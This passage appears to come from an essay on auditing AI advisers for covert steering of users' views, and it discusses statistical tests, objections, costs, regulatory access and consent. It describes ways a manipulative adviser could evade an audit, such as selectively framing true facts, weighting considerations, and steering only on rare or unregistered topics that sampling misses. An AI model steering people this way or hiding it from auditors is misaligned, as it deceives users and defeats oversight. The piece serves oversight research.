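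But if there is even a 2% chance of a shared fault that would make all three signs come out positive regardless of the truth, the combined ratio falls to about 18 and the probability to 49%. Such a fault could occur if the auditor used the same biased model to sort survey answers and review conversations, so she should have separate teams do these two tasks with separate tools.

### Objections to the audit

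A sceptic could object that an adviser can steer people with a careful selection of truths and still pass all these tests. Reviewers would find no false statements, and users might reason perfectly, like the judge in the Bayesian persuasion example. The count of reports answers part of this objection, but it requires a complete list of considerations made by people who don't depend on the adviser. If the experts learned about reactors from the adviser, their list may have the same gaps. On questions of value, no list can be complete, because people disagree about which considerations belong on it. An adviser could also discuss both waste and electricity prices in every conversation and still steer people by how much weight it gives each one.

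An adviser might also answer honestly on the registered topics and steer on others. To guard against this, the auditor could choose the topics at random and keep the list secret until the tests are over. But if the adviser steers on only one topic in 200, a random sample of 20 will miss it nine times out of ten.

Cost is another problem. Paying 2,000 people $50 a month to give up their advisers for two years would cost $2.4 million, not counting interviews. The auditor can save money by using the signs that are cheap to check to decide where to run the expensive tests, but she would miss any steering that doesn't leave those signs. To catch it, she would also have to run the full audit on some topics where nothing seems wrong.

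She also needs access that companies may not want to give. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give vetted researchers access. These risks include harm to civic discourse and elections. But they think EU law is unlikely to prevent the harms biased AI edits might cause, and they point out that introducing such biases is still legal.

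Someone who consents to share a conversation may reveal things about a friend who hasn't agreed. People assigned to an adviser with a known lean should be told about it, but telling them may weaken the effect the auditor wants to measure. The auditor could instead ask them beforehand to accept that their adviser might lean one way, and tell them which way afterwards, but by then the adviser may have changed how they voted.

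People who agree to live without advisers may also fall behind at work, and they will still read websites that AI helped to write. Over a long reflection, the group would have to last for generations, and children born into it wouldn't have consented. If they can leave as adults, those who stay may be the ones who most distrust advisers, which would gradually make the group a worse comparison.
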